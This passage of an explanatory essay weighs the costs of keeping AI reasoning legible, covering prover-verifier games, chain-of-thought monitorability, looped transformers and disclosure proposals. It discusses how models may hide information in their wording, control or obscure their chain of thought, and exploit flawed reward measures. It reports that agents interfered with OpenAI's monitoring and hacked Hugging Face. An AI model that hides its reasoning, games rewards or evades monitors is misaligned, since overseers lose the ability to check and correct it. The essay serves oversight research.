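- Subtle mistakes can survive for years. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map for eleven years before someone found the flaw.
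- Checking is harder when the producer is trying to deceive the checker.

Christiano granted that somebody could design a computer chip that only looked useful. But he expected this to be much harder than designing a useful chip, and thought people would recognise a good argument that exposed the fraud. The physics debates that he and Barnes reported in 2020 are a reason for doubt, because the honest debater often couldn't find the flaw in the opponent's argument.

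Some of the mathematics of 2026 bears on this dispute. The Jacobian counterexample was very hard to find, but a student can check it. A computer can check the Riemann proof, and the check works even if the author is careless or hostile. Lean would have rejected Kempe's flawed proof. These results support Christiano wherever people can state exactly what they want. They give less support to a comprehensibility limit, since hardly anyone can read the Riemann proof.

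Neither result shows whether people could check a plan that acts on the world, where there is no equivalent of Lean. AI now writes most of the new code at several large companies, which is evidence of how much it can produce, but people may or may not be checking that code well.

### What it costs to write clearly

A limit can reduce performance by requiring the AI to make its work clear, or by requiring people to refuse a good result because nobody understands it. AlphaGo's Move 37 is an example of the second effect. Experiments with language models have mostly measured the first effect, because researchers need problems whose answers they already know.

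Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems, at first rewarding it only for correct answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. People made nearly twice as many errors with the highly trained model's solutions as with less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The model had started solving each problem in several ways, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. People had most trouble with problems that the model often got wrong, which is where checking would be most useful.

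The team then trained the model through a game with a much smaller one:

1. The small model, called the *verifier*, learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. It has had about a thousandth of the large model's initial training.
2. The large model, called the *prover*, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
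3. The verifier is trained afresh with the sneaky solutions among its examples, so the old tricks stop working. The prover then has to find new ones.

After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it had when only correct answers counted. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final scores as 60% with the game and 80% without it.

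Twenty percentage points is a large loss, but a better method might avoid much of it. Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may be too pessimistic because the prover had to work out its answer and explain it in the same text. They also used a single set of fairly easy problems. Anyone who checked the solutions could have solved the problems alone with a little more time, so the experiment doesn't measure what people would lose by refusing discoveries beyond their understanding.

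### What it costs to reason in one language

DeepSeek measured a smaller cost. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so when the company trained the finished R1, it added a reward for keeping to the language it wanted:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a training reward equal to the share of words in the model's chain of thought that are in the target language. A chain of thought with 1,000 words, 50 of them in the wrong language, earns 0.95. The paper reports that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance. In a test on a smaller model, maths results stayed about the same and programming results were slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the text more readable, so the reward is close to a deliberate comprehensibility limit, although its purpose was not safety. The reward also doesn't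 ensure that the text is understandable, since nonsense written entirely in the target language would earn full marks.

Preventing a finished model from switching languages can reduce accuracy more than training it to use one language. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this to models that reason in Chinese and English, and accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems. R1 had learned to reason in one language during training, while these models had come to rely on switching before they were stopped, which may explain the difference. Not every switch was useful, however. When the team trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help and used it to guide the model, accuracy rose by 2.92 points. Restricting language can also improve accuracy, as it did in other tests across 15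 languages when models were forced to reason in the Latin or Chinese script.

The loss in capability also depends on who has to understand the model. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a model trained to reason and answer in the language of the question. Without the reward for matching the question's language, the model became more accurate but answered every question in English. A hospital whose nurses all read English could use the more accurate version, but one with nurses who read only Spanish would have to give up the extra accuracy.

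### Do better models write less readable reasoning?

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for the same trade-off in released models. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on maths, science and logic problems. They then showed two small models a growing share of each chain and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. Reasoning that skips important steps should give little help to a weaker model.

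More accurate models had a slight tendency to write less helpful reasoning. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.39, where 0 means no relation and −1 means exact opposites. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but came eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking came first for helpfulness and was also among the most accurate, at 70%. These models differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that making a particular model's reasoning more helpful would reduce its accuracy. More helpful reasoning may, however, take more computing power. Kimi-K2-Thinking and two other models that ranked high for helpfulness wrote about 3,800 to 4,800 tokens per problem on average, compared with 686 for the briefest model.

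Comparing different ways of training the same model gives better evidence. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) made this comparison using Emmons and colleagues' measure of legibility. Training for correct answers alone lowered the legibility score by 2.1 points. Training the model with several other models as "listeners" kept the average score at 94.1 and also improved accuracy. The conflict between accuracy and legibility was much smaller than the one Kirchner and colleagues found.

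Reports on DeepSeek's models also vary. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1 and R1-Zero often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a clear answer. But *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test with the same code but a different hosting company, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original test, 29.4% of examples scored above 7, while in the new one none scored above 5. Some of the nonsense may therefore have come from how the hosting company ran the model rather than from its training.

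### When a readable model costs nothing

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She rejected the common belief that this must reduce accuracy. When the data are meaningful, well-organised facts such as a patient's age and heart rate, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. She reasoned that many different models may fit such data almost equally well, and that at least one of them is likely to be simple. Consistent with this, Caruana and colleagues' readable model for readmissions almost matched the best opaque one.

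Rudin's claim does not carry over directly to language models. A heart rate means the same thing in every patient's record, so a doctor can look at a graph of its effect. The word "discharge" means different things in different sentences, and a language model has to infer which meaning applies from thousands of other words. Nobody has a short list of meaningful facts from which to write a discharge policy. But a hospital could still predict readmissions with a readable model, with almost no loss of accuracy, and use a language model only for tasks such as reading doctors' notes.

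Some researchers are trying to make language models themselves more readable. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a training method that pushes small units inside the network to act as clear detectors, which a person can interpret. With too much pressure, the units became "dead constants", which were perfectly clear only because they gave the same output for any text. Requiring each unit's output to vary by at least a minimum amount restored the units' readability and the model's quality.

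The result is encouraging but preliminary. The models had 125 million parameters, while GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many, and each result came from a single training run. It is also unclear whether being able to read every unit would help a person understand much of a long plan that the units produced together.

### Applying the limit only where the stakes are high

A hospital could lose less of the adviser's benefit by applying the limit only to tasks where a decision could do serious harm. Suppose the limit takes away 2% of the benefit in every task, and these high-stakes tasks provide a tenth of the total benefit. The hospital would then lose 0.2% of the total benefit instead of 2%.

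The hospital would then have to know in advance which decisions are dangerous. Reserving Ward 6 looks like a routine question about beds, so the limit probably wouldn't apply to it. A long series of small decisions could also leave the hospital unable to control its direction, even if no single decision was important enough for anyone to insist on understanding it.

This approach suits a limit on outputs, because the hospital can decide which recommendations need an explanation. A limit on training is harder to restrict to certain tasks, because one network learns from all of them. Yudkowsky similarly argues, in the edition published by MIRI, that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because what it learns from one applies to the other. An adviser rewarded for results in scheduling cleaners might learn to exploit flaws in how those results are measured, and then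 do the same with beds. Using separate models for the two jobs would reduce this risk, at some extra expense.

### Giving overseers better tools

Better tools would let overseers accept more of an AI's good ideas, so the limit would sacrifice less capability. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, uses the example of errors in computer code. People miss many of them, but if a model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, a programmer can easily judge whether the error is real. A similar tool at the hospital might flag that Ward 6 has unusually few recorded readmissions. The head of discharge planning could then have somebody check the ward's records.

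This does not weaken the safety case if she understands the plan better after using the tool. She should then be able to explain it herself and predict when it would fail. If the tool only tells her that the plan is sound, she is trusting one AI's assessment of another's plan, and the hospital's approval procedure no longer ensures that she understands what she approves.

Kirchner and colleagues' experiment suggests that a more capable verifier isn't always better. When they used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to follow. A verifier a tenth the size of the one in their main experiment was too weak, and training became unstable. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power behaved similarly and avoided both problems. The team could not rule out that other training settings would have made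 the largest and smallest verifiers work. Still, a verifier that is much more capable than the overseer may accept work that the overseer can't follow.

### Translating results afterwards

A developer could also let one model solve a problem in any way that works, then have another turn the solution into something people can check. Kirchner and colleagues proposed this as a way to avoid the legibility tax, and Kim and Lee tested it on school maths. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions to convince a smaller verifier without changing the answers. The translator lost reward when it made a wrong answer especially convincing.

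The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% were right after translation. A model trained with a version of the original game, which had to solve and explain each problem in one text, scored 22.3%. In this experiment, translation therefore avoided almost all of the loss of accuracy. Part of the difference may instead be because the model in the original game had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, but they observed that the translations became shorter and better organised.

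Translation preserves the least of the original safety case. The solver still learns from outcomes, so training still rewards it for exploiting flaws in the measure. A translation may also justify an answer without revealing how the solver reached it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish the justification from the process, since a person can check a mathematical solution without knowing how its author thought of it. In mathematics, a valid proof is enough. At the hospital, however, the translator could write a persuasive case for Ward 6 based on its free beds and low readmission rate, and leave out the software.

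Kim and Lee could penalise convincing wrong answers only because they knew the right ones, and nobody has a set of correct answers for discharge plans. Translation does have one safety advantage over training a model to reason legibly, because it puts no pressure on the solver's own chain of thought, so a monitor may still find useful evidence there.

Translation can also preserve some of people's ability to steer, if the explanation is true. A hospital can sometimes test the explanation. If the translated plan explains Ward 6's low readmission rate by the quality of its nurses, the hospital can move those nurses to another ward for a few months and see whether that ward's rate falls.

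## Whether developers keep the limit under competition

A hospital can refuse a plan it doesn't understand, but the developer determines how the AI model reasons by building and training it. A developer that gives up performance to keep the model's reasoning readable may lose the hospital's business to a competitor that doesn't.

### Why training everything together tends to win

Ought's 2022 essay describes outcome-based optimisation as an *attractor*, a state that systems tend to move towards. A developer starts with a system whose parts each have a meaningful job, then adjusts all the parts together to raise the whole system's performance score. The score nearly always rises, but the parts stop making sense on their own.

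The reason is simple. Some settings of a system leave every part doing its original job, and many others do not, so

best score with any settings ≥ best score with every part doing its original job

Training everything together won't always find the best settings, but it can look in more places.

Suppose one part of the hospital's adviser estimates each patient's risk of mixing up medicines, and another part uses those estimates to decide whom a nurse should phone first. A nurse can check the estimates against patients' records. The developer then adjusts both parts together to lower readmissions. The first part gradually starts giving high scores to patients who live alone, because phoning them prevents more readmissions. Patients may well benefit, but the number labelled "risk of mixing up medicines" now measures something else, so a nurse who trusts the label will check the wrong patients'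 pills.

A system can also move partly away from the limit. A developer can build a question-answering system by training separate networks on human examples to write search queries, pick out relevant passages and summarise them. Ought contrasts this with WebGPT, which learned whatever search strategies led to highly rated final answers. WebGPT's queries are still readable, although training selected them for their results.

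Ought thought in 2022 that process-based systems were still ahead, because most of the world's software used little machine learning and used it for small steps such as ranking search results. Developers didn't have to give up performance to keep that lead. In computer vision and language processing, where people had tried both approaches, systems trained end to end had come to perform much better than structured ones. Ought believed that DeepMind and OpenAI favoured outcomes for reasons besides competition: they had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and their researchers leaned towards outcomes even where that worked less well.

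### Could a readable system keep itself readable?

Ought hoped that process-based systems could become an attractor too, by policing changes to themselves:

1. One part of the system suggests a change, such as adjusting some of a network's numbers because this improves the overall results, and gives its reasons.
2. Another part examines the suggestion and weighs its costs and benefits.
3. It rejects the change if a component would no longer have a clear role of its own.

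At the hospital, this second part would block the adjustment to the medicine estimates, even though readmissions would have fallen.

Ought admits that this pull looks much weaker than the pull towards outcomes. It works only inside a single system, and it assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and those that don't. Self-policing can stop a system from drifting by accident, but the developer can still remove the checker. If a rival's adviser prevents more readmissions, the developer may decide that its own checker is too strict.

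### Microsoft's stated limit

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued for a deliberate comprehensibility limit. He said that some capability must be given up so that people can control AI in language they understand.

Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay by Suleyman, is less specific. It describes very advanced AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits" and that tends to specialise in particular domains. These limits restrict a system's scope and independence, but a specialised system can still baffle experts, as AlphaGo did.

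Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), the models should make their reasoning visible at all times and should be unable to conceal actions or obscure communication. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) describes this as a ban on hiding their reasoning. Any other AI system that a model delegates work to must meet at least the same safety standards. If those standards include visible reasoning, a Microsoft model wouldn't be allowed to delegate work to a system that hides its reasoning.

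The draft rule against hiding reasoning, as Gibson and Bishop describe it, is weaker than Suleyman's statement. A model can show all its reasoning in a form that nobody at the hospital can follow. It can also do most of its thinking in its internal numbers and write down very little, without hiding any of what it writes. The draft rule might allow such a model, while Suleyman's position would rule out building it if people could no longer control it in language they understand.

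Rewarding models for reasoning that looks open would carry the same risk as penalising them for writing about hacks. Microsoft could avoid this risk by applying the rule to its own decisions about which models to build, and not using the models' reasoning to calculate the reward.

Microsoft has yet to show how it will apply the code. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reported in September that the company was not yet using the principles in training. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide models from 2027. The main test will be whether Microsoft follows the code if it finds a less readable design that clearly performs better.

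### How recurrent depth works

OpenAI may already have faced such a choice with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. At the start of that month, the technology news site *The Information* reported that Astra used *recurrent depth* (also known as a looped transformer). *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that this technique lets a model do more of its thinking "in its head" before it has to write anything.

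An ordinary transformer goes through its stack of layers once for each token, while a looped one goes through some of them several times. Suppose a network has 50 layers and runs the middle 40 four times. The longest chain of steps it can complete before writing a token is then

5 + (4 × 40) + 5 = 170

instead of 50. A calculation of 10,050 steps in a row, which would take an ordinary 50-layer network at least 200 written tokens, would take this one only 59. If it ran the middle layers 251 times, it could fit the whole calculation in before writing a single token.

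The repeated layers reuse the same stored numbers, so the network gets deeper without getting larger. Hashim points out that this is commercially valuable because a developer can get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

A looped model still writes down some of its reasoning, unlike a model that reasons entirely in latent states, but it may need less text. Each added loop moves it closer to *neuralese*, the term researchers use for unreadable internal reasoning.

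### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

*The Information*'s source was anonymous. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), which reviews evidence up to mid-October, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the technique. OpenAI did confirm several of the effects that people feared from it, mostly in Astra's *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities and risks.

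| Claim about Astra | Source |
|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth. | An anonymous person with knowledge of its development |
| The depth of its computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Its chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. | OpenAI's system card |
| It can do far more tasks without any chain of thought. | OpenAI's system card |
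| It can control what its chain of thought contains much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. | OpenAI's system card |

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the first claim, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki answered that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and cited the depth figure as evidence that it could still do so. GPT-4, from 2023, could do little reasoning in one step. If Astra can go at most twice as deep, Hashim reasons, it must still write down much of its thinking. In the 50-layer example, doubling the depth would cut the minimum writing from 200 tokens to 100.

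Pachocki's figure is good evidence against the fear that Astra had stopped needing text altogether. It is much weaker evidence about how far monitoring had weakened, because depth measures how many steps a model can take in a row, not how much it gets done in each. A grandmaster who looks three moves ahead sees far more than a beginner who does the same. OpenAI itself says that Astra can do far more without writing than earlier models could. This may be because a modest increase in depth has large effects, or because better training has taught the model to do more with each step. Either way, a developer can keep depth within a fixed bound and still produce a model that leaves much more of its reasoning unwritten.

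OpenAI examined these causes in a November 2026 study that covers pretraining and reinforcement learning as well as architecture. In it, OpenAI forecasts that monitoring will get harder.

Pachocki's answer did not fully reassure Greenblatt. Some critics also object on principle, because they want a norm that no company ever gives up monitorability for performance. A norm without exceptions is harder to weaken, because once people accept twice the depth of GPT-4, the next company can ask for three times. But developers had been making networks larger for years, which also reduces the need for written reasoning, and a strict norm would have forbidden that too. Its supporters would have to explain why it should forbid looping layers but allow adding more.

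This is the bright-line problem that Ought foresaw. If OpenAI could have built a deeper and better Astra and chose not to, it may have been keeping a loose comprehensibility limit. Pachocki's figure would fit that explanation, but it would fit equally well if extra loops had stopped helping, in which case the company gave up nothing.

### Anthropic and Google

Neither of OpenAI's main rivals reports that its models are as easy to monitor as before. Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic has raised concerns like OpenAI's, particularly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better at controlling its chain of thought than the earlier Mythos Preview, at least with the most effective prompt. Anthropic's automated audits also keep finding reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, although its more powerful models do better on this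 measure.

Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models" but says its chain of thought remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". The company also found that Argon is no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its reasoning, after adjusting for reasoning length. That is only mildly reassuring, because Cheng had singled out Gemini 3.1 Pro as the best at this of any model of its time.

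These reports suggest a gradual decline at all three companies rather than a sudden switch to latent reasoning. Davies and Bearman know of no leading model confirmed to use a fully latent design, but they expect competition to make such a design attractive.

Even the text that models write may be getting harder to follow. OpenAI published a report on AI agents that had interfered with the company's monitoring, and it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the agents' own reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume OpenAI added them because readers would have struggled with the original. Anyone who relied on the interpretations would have to trust whoever wrote them.

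### Five things developers could disclose

If the decline is gradual, outsiders may not notice it until monitoring fails. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to publish a small set of regular measurements. They collected 21 candidates and scored each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how much it would reveal, whether an outsider could verify it and how willing companies would be to publish it. About ten researchers commented on the leading candidates. The five that Davies and Bearman chose correspond to five conditions that monitoring needs, and they audited how far OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already report each one:

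| What to disclose | What it would show | Reporting so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and basic facts about the architecture | Whether the model still has to write out complex reasoning | Some developers have shared raw reasoning with METR, an independent evaluator. |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can read the text | All three give evidence. Google uses a 0–4 score like the one proposed. |
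| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Anthropic and OpenAI use different tests. Google's safety reports don't cover it systematically. |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor | All three report results from different tests. |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning | All three report comparisons, with different tasks and measures. |

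No company reports the full set, but each item has been reported by at least one company, so developers have not shown any of the scheme's requirements to be impossible.

Faithfulness needs several tests because it can fail in different ways. Planted hints, like those in Anthropic's experiment, can reveal that a model settled on an answer first and made up a justification afterwards. Another model may need to produce text to think, even though what the text says has little to do with its thinking. Researchers can detect this by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes as it should. A model might also hide information in its choice of words. If it does worse after researchers reword its reasoning without changing the meaning, the original wording probably carried hidden information.

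Uplift is easy to misread when a developer publishes only one number. OpenAI's monitor for programming hacks had an uplift of 35 points, from 60% to 95%. Suppose the uplift for a later model is only 15 points:

| | Actions only | With reasoning | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning has become less informative | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| Monitoring of actions has improved | 82% | 97% | 15 points |

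The first developer has lost some of its ability to catch hacks, while the second is safer than before. Davies and Bearman ask companies to report the scores behind the uplift, which would let a reader tell these cases apart.

They deliberately let developers choose the tests, so that developers can use the best ones available and have less chance to game a fixed one. They criticize current reporting partly because it makes developers hard to compare, but leaving the choice of tests open has the same effect. A developer could also make itself look good by picking the test on which its model does best. Some shared tests, perhaps replaced every year, would make comparison easier but allow a little more gaming.

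The first item on the list matters most, because outsiders can't check the other four without the raw reasoning. Developers have understandable reasons to withhold it. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architectural details with outside evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of leaks. Google says it may give access to raw reasoning when an assurance objective justifies it. Davies and Bearman would therefore restrict access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified evaluators. A hospital would rarely qualify, so it would have to rely on what those evaluators told it.

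### Would disclosure be enough?

Davies and Bearman present it as an advantage that their disclosure scheme "would not constrain what developers do, only what they report", though they hope it will indirectly change what developers do. Most leading developers seem to regard monitorability as important, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Microsoft and the three audited companies belong, has published on the subject. But each company may hesitate to make sacrifices for readable reasoning without some assurance that its competitors are doing the same.

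Whether assurance is enough depends on what a company would gain by breaking ranks. Suppose two companies each value the possible results as follows, with made-up numbers that combine profit and safety:

| | Rival keeps reasoning readable | Rival gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps reasoning readable | 10 | 4 |
| Company gives it up | 8 | 6 |

If the company expects its rival to give up readable reasoning, it will do the same, because that gets it 6 instead of 4. If it can see that the rival is keeping readable reasoning, it will do so too, because that gets it 10 instead of 8. In this case, disclosure could keep the limit in place without penalties.

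If a company that gave up readable reasoning alone would take many of its rival's customers, its payoff for doing so might be 12 instead of 8. It would then do better by giving up readable reasoning whatever the rival did, even though both companies would prefer 10 each to 6 each. Knowing what the rival is doing would no longer help, but bad publicity might. If it reduced the company's payoff by 3, the 12 would fall to 9, and keeping the reasoning readable would again be the better choice as long as the rival did so too.

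Astra suggests that the publicity may not be a strong enough deterrent. OpenAI's report of reduced monitorability drew heavy scrutiny, including from a US senator, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman accept that reputation alone may therefore not be enough. The episode may also discourage other companies from reporting such results, since OpenAI attracted much of the criticism by publishing them. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company can avoid this scrutiny by measuring less. Requiring every developer to measure and report monitorability would remove that advantage.

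Ought had hoped that trouble with early advanced systems would make people switch to process-based ones, at least where the stakes were highest. Such trouble came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity, but it wasn't running at the time. The company then released Astra, a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Astra's design was probably settled before the attack, so its release is weak evidence about how developers respond when they have time to change course. The attack also showed that a developer can accept a less capable model to keep its reasoning readable and still get no benefit, because no monitor is running.

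### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders might trust the companies' reports more if independent evaluators could check them on site. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees, so they could verify safety practices and report incidents. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) describes this as part of a plan to slow AI development, under which companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards.

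Such evaluators could settle questions like the one about Astra's architecture within days, without publishing the design. They could also check that a company's monitors are switched on. Davies and Bearman recommend that embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation repeat their audit, because public documents mostly contain the results of companies' private tests.

Suleyman also wants companies to disclose to responsible third parties how capable their models are. He told Herrera that the industry had discussed embedded evaluators for years without settling who would be neutral, what the job would involve, when it would start or how regulators would fit in. People can know how capable a model is without being able to follow its reasoning, so an agreement on capabilities would support a comprehensibility limit only if it also covered monitorability.

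Competitors who agree to restrict their products may also break antitrust law, so AI executives have suggested that a coordinated slowdown would need the US government's consent. A shared promise not to build less readable models might carry the same risk, but publishing test results should be much safer. The government seemed unlikely to help, since President Trump had called AI doomsday scenarios exaggerated that same weekend.

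### What a binding rule would have to measure

A government could instead require readable reasoning by law. Ought thought that future laws, perhaps like existing ones on algorithmic transparency, might strengthen process-based systems. A law would apply to every company in its territory, including those that would break a voluntary promise. Choosing what to regulate is difficult, because a poor choice could make monitoring worse.

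A limit on depth would be easy to state, and an inspector with access to the architecture could check it. But a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra, if Pachocki's figure is right. Under a depth limit, developers would have good reason to seek the same performance in ways the rule didn't cover, such as training models to do more within each step.

A law could require a minimum legibility score, which would catch models whose reasoning drifts into shorthand that people can't read. It would also give developers a reason to train on the score, which Emmons and colleagues advise against. The hospital might then get clear paragraphs that had little to do with the model's reasoning, which would be worse for it than confusing paragraphs that reflected the reasoning accurately.

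The most direct rule would limit what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Inspectors could switch off the chain of thought and test whether the model could still plan a break-in or falsify a set of patient records. If it could, the developer would have to change the model or restrict its use. The rule would cover looping, larger networks and better training, because all of them increase the ability being tested. Developers would also give up the most under this rule, because the ability to do hard things without writing them down is a large part of what makes a model fast and useful, and they may have no way to remove it only for dangerous tasks.

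Such a rule would therefore be easier to defend for a few jobs than for every model. A regulator could let hospitals use any model to schedule cleaners, but if an AI sets discharge dates without a doctor's approval, require a model that can't do complex planning without writing it down. Developers would then have a market for readable models even if their strongest models were no longer readable. The rule would do little about what the strongest models did inside the companies that built them.
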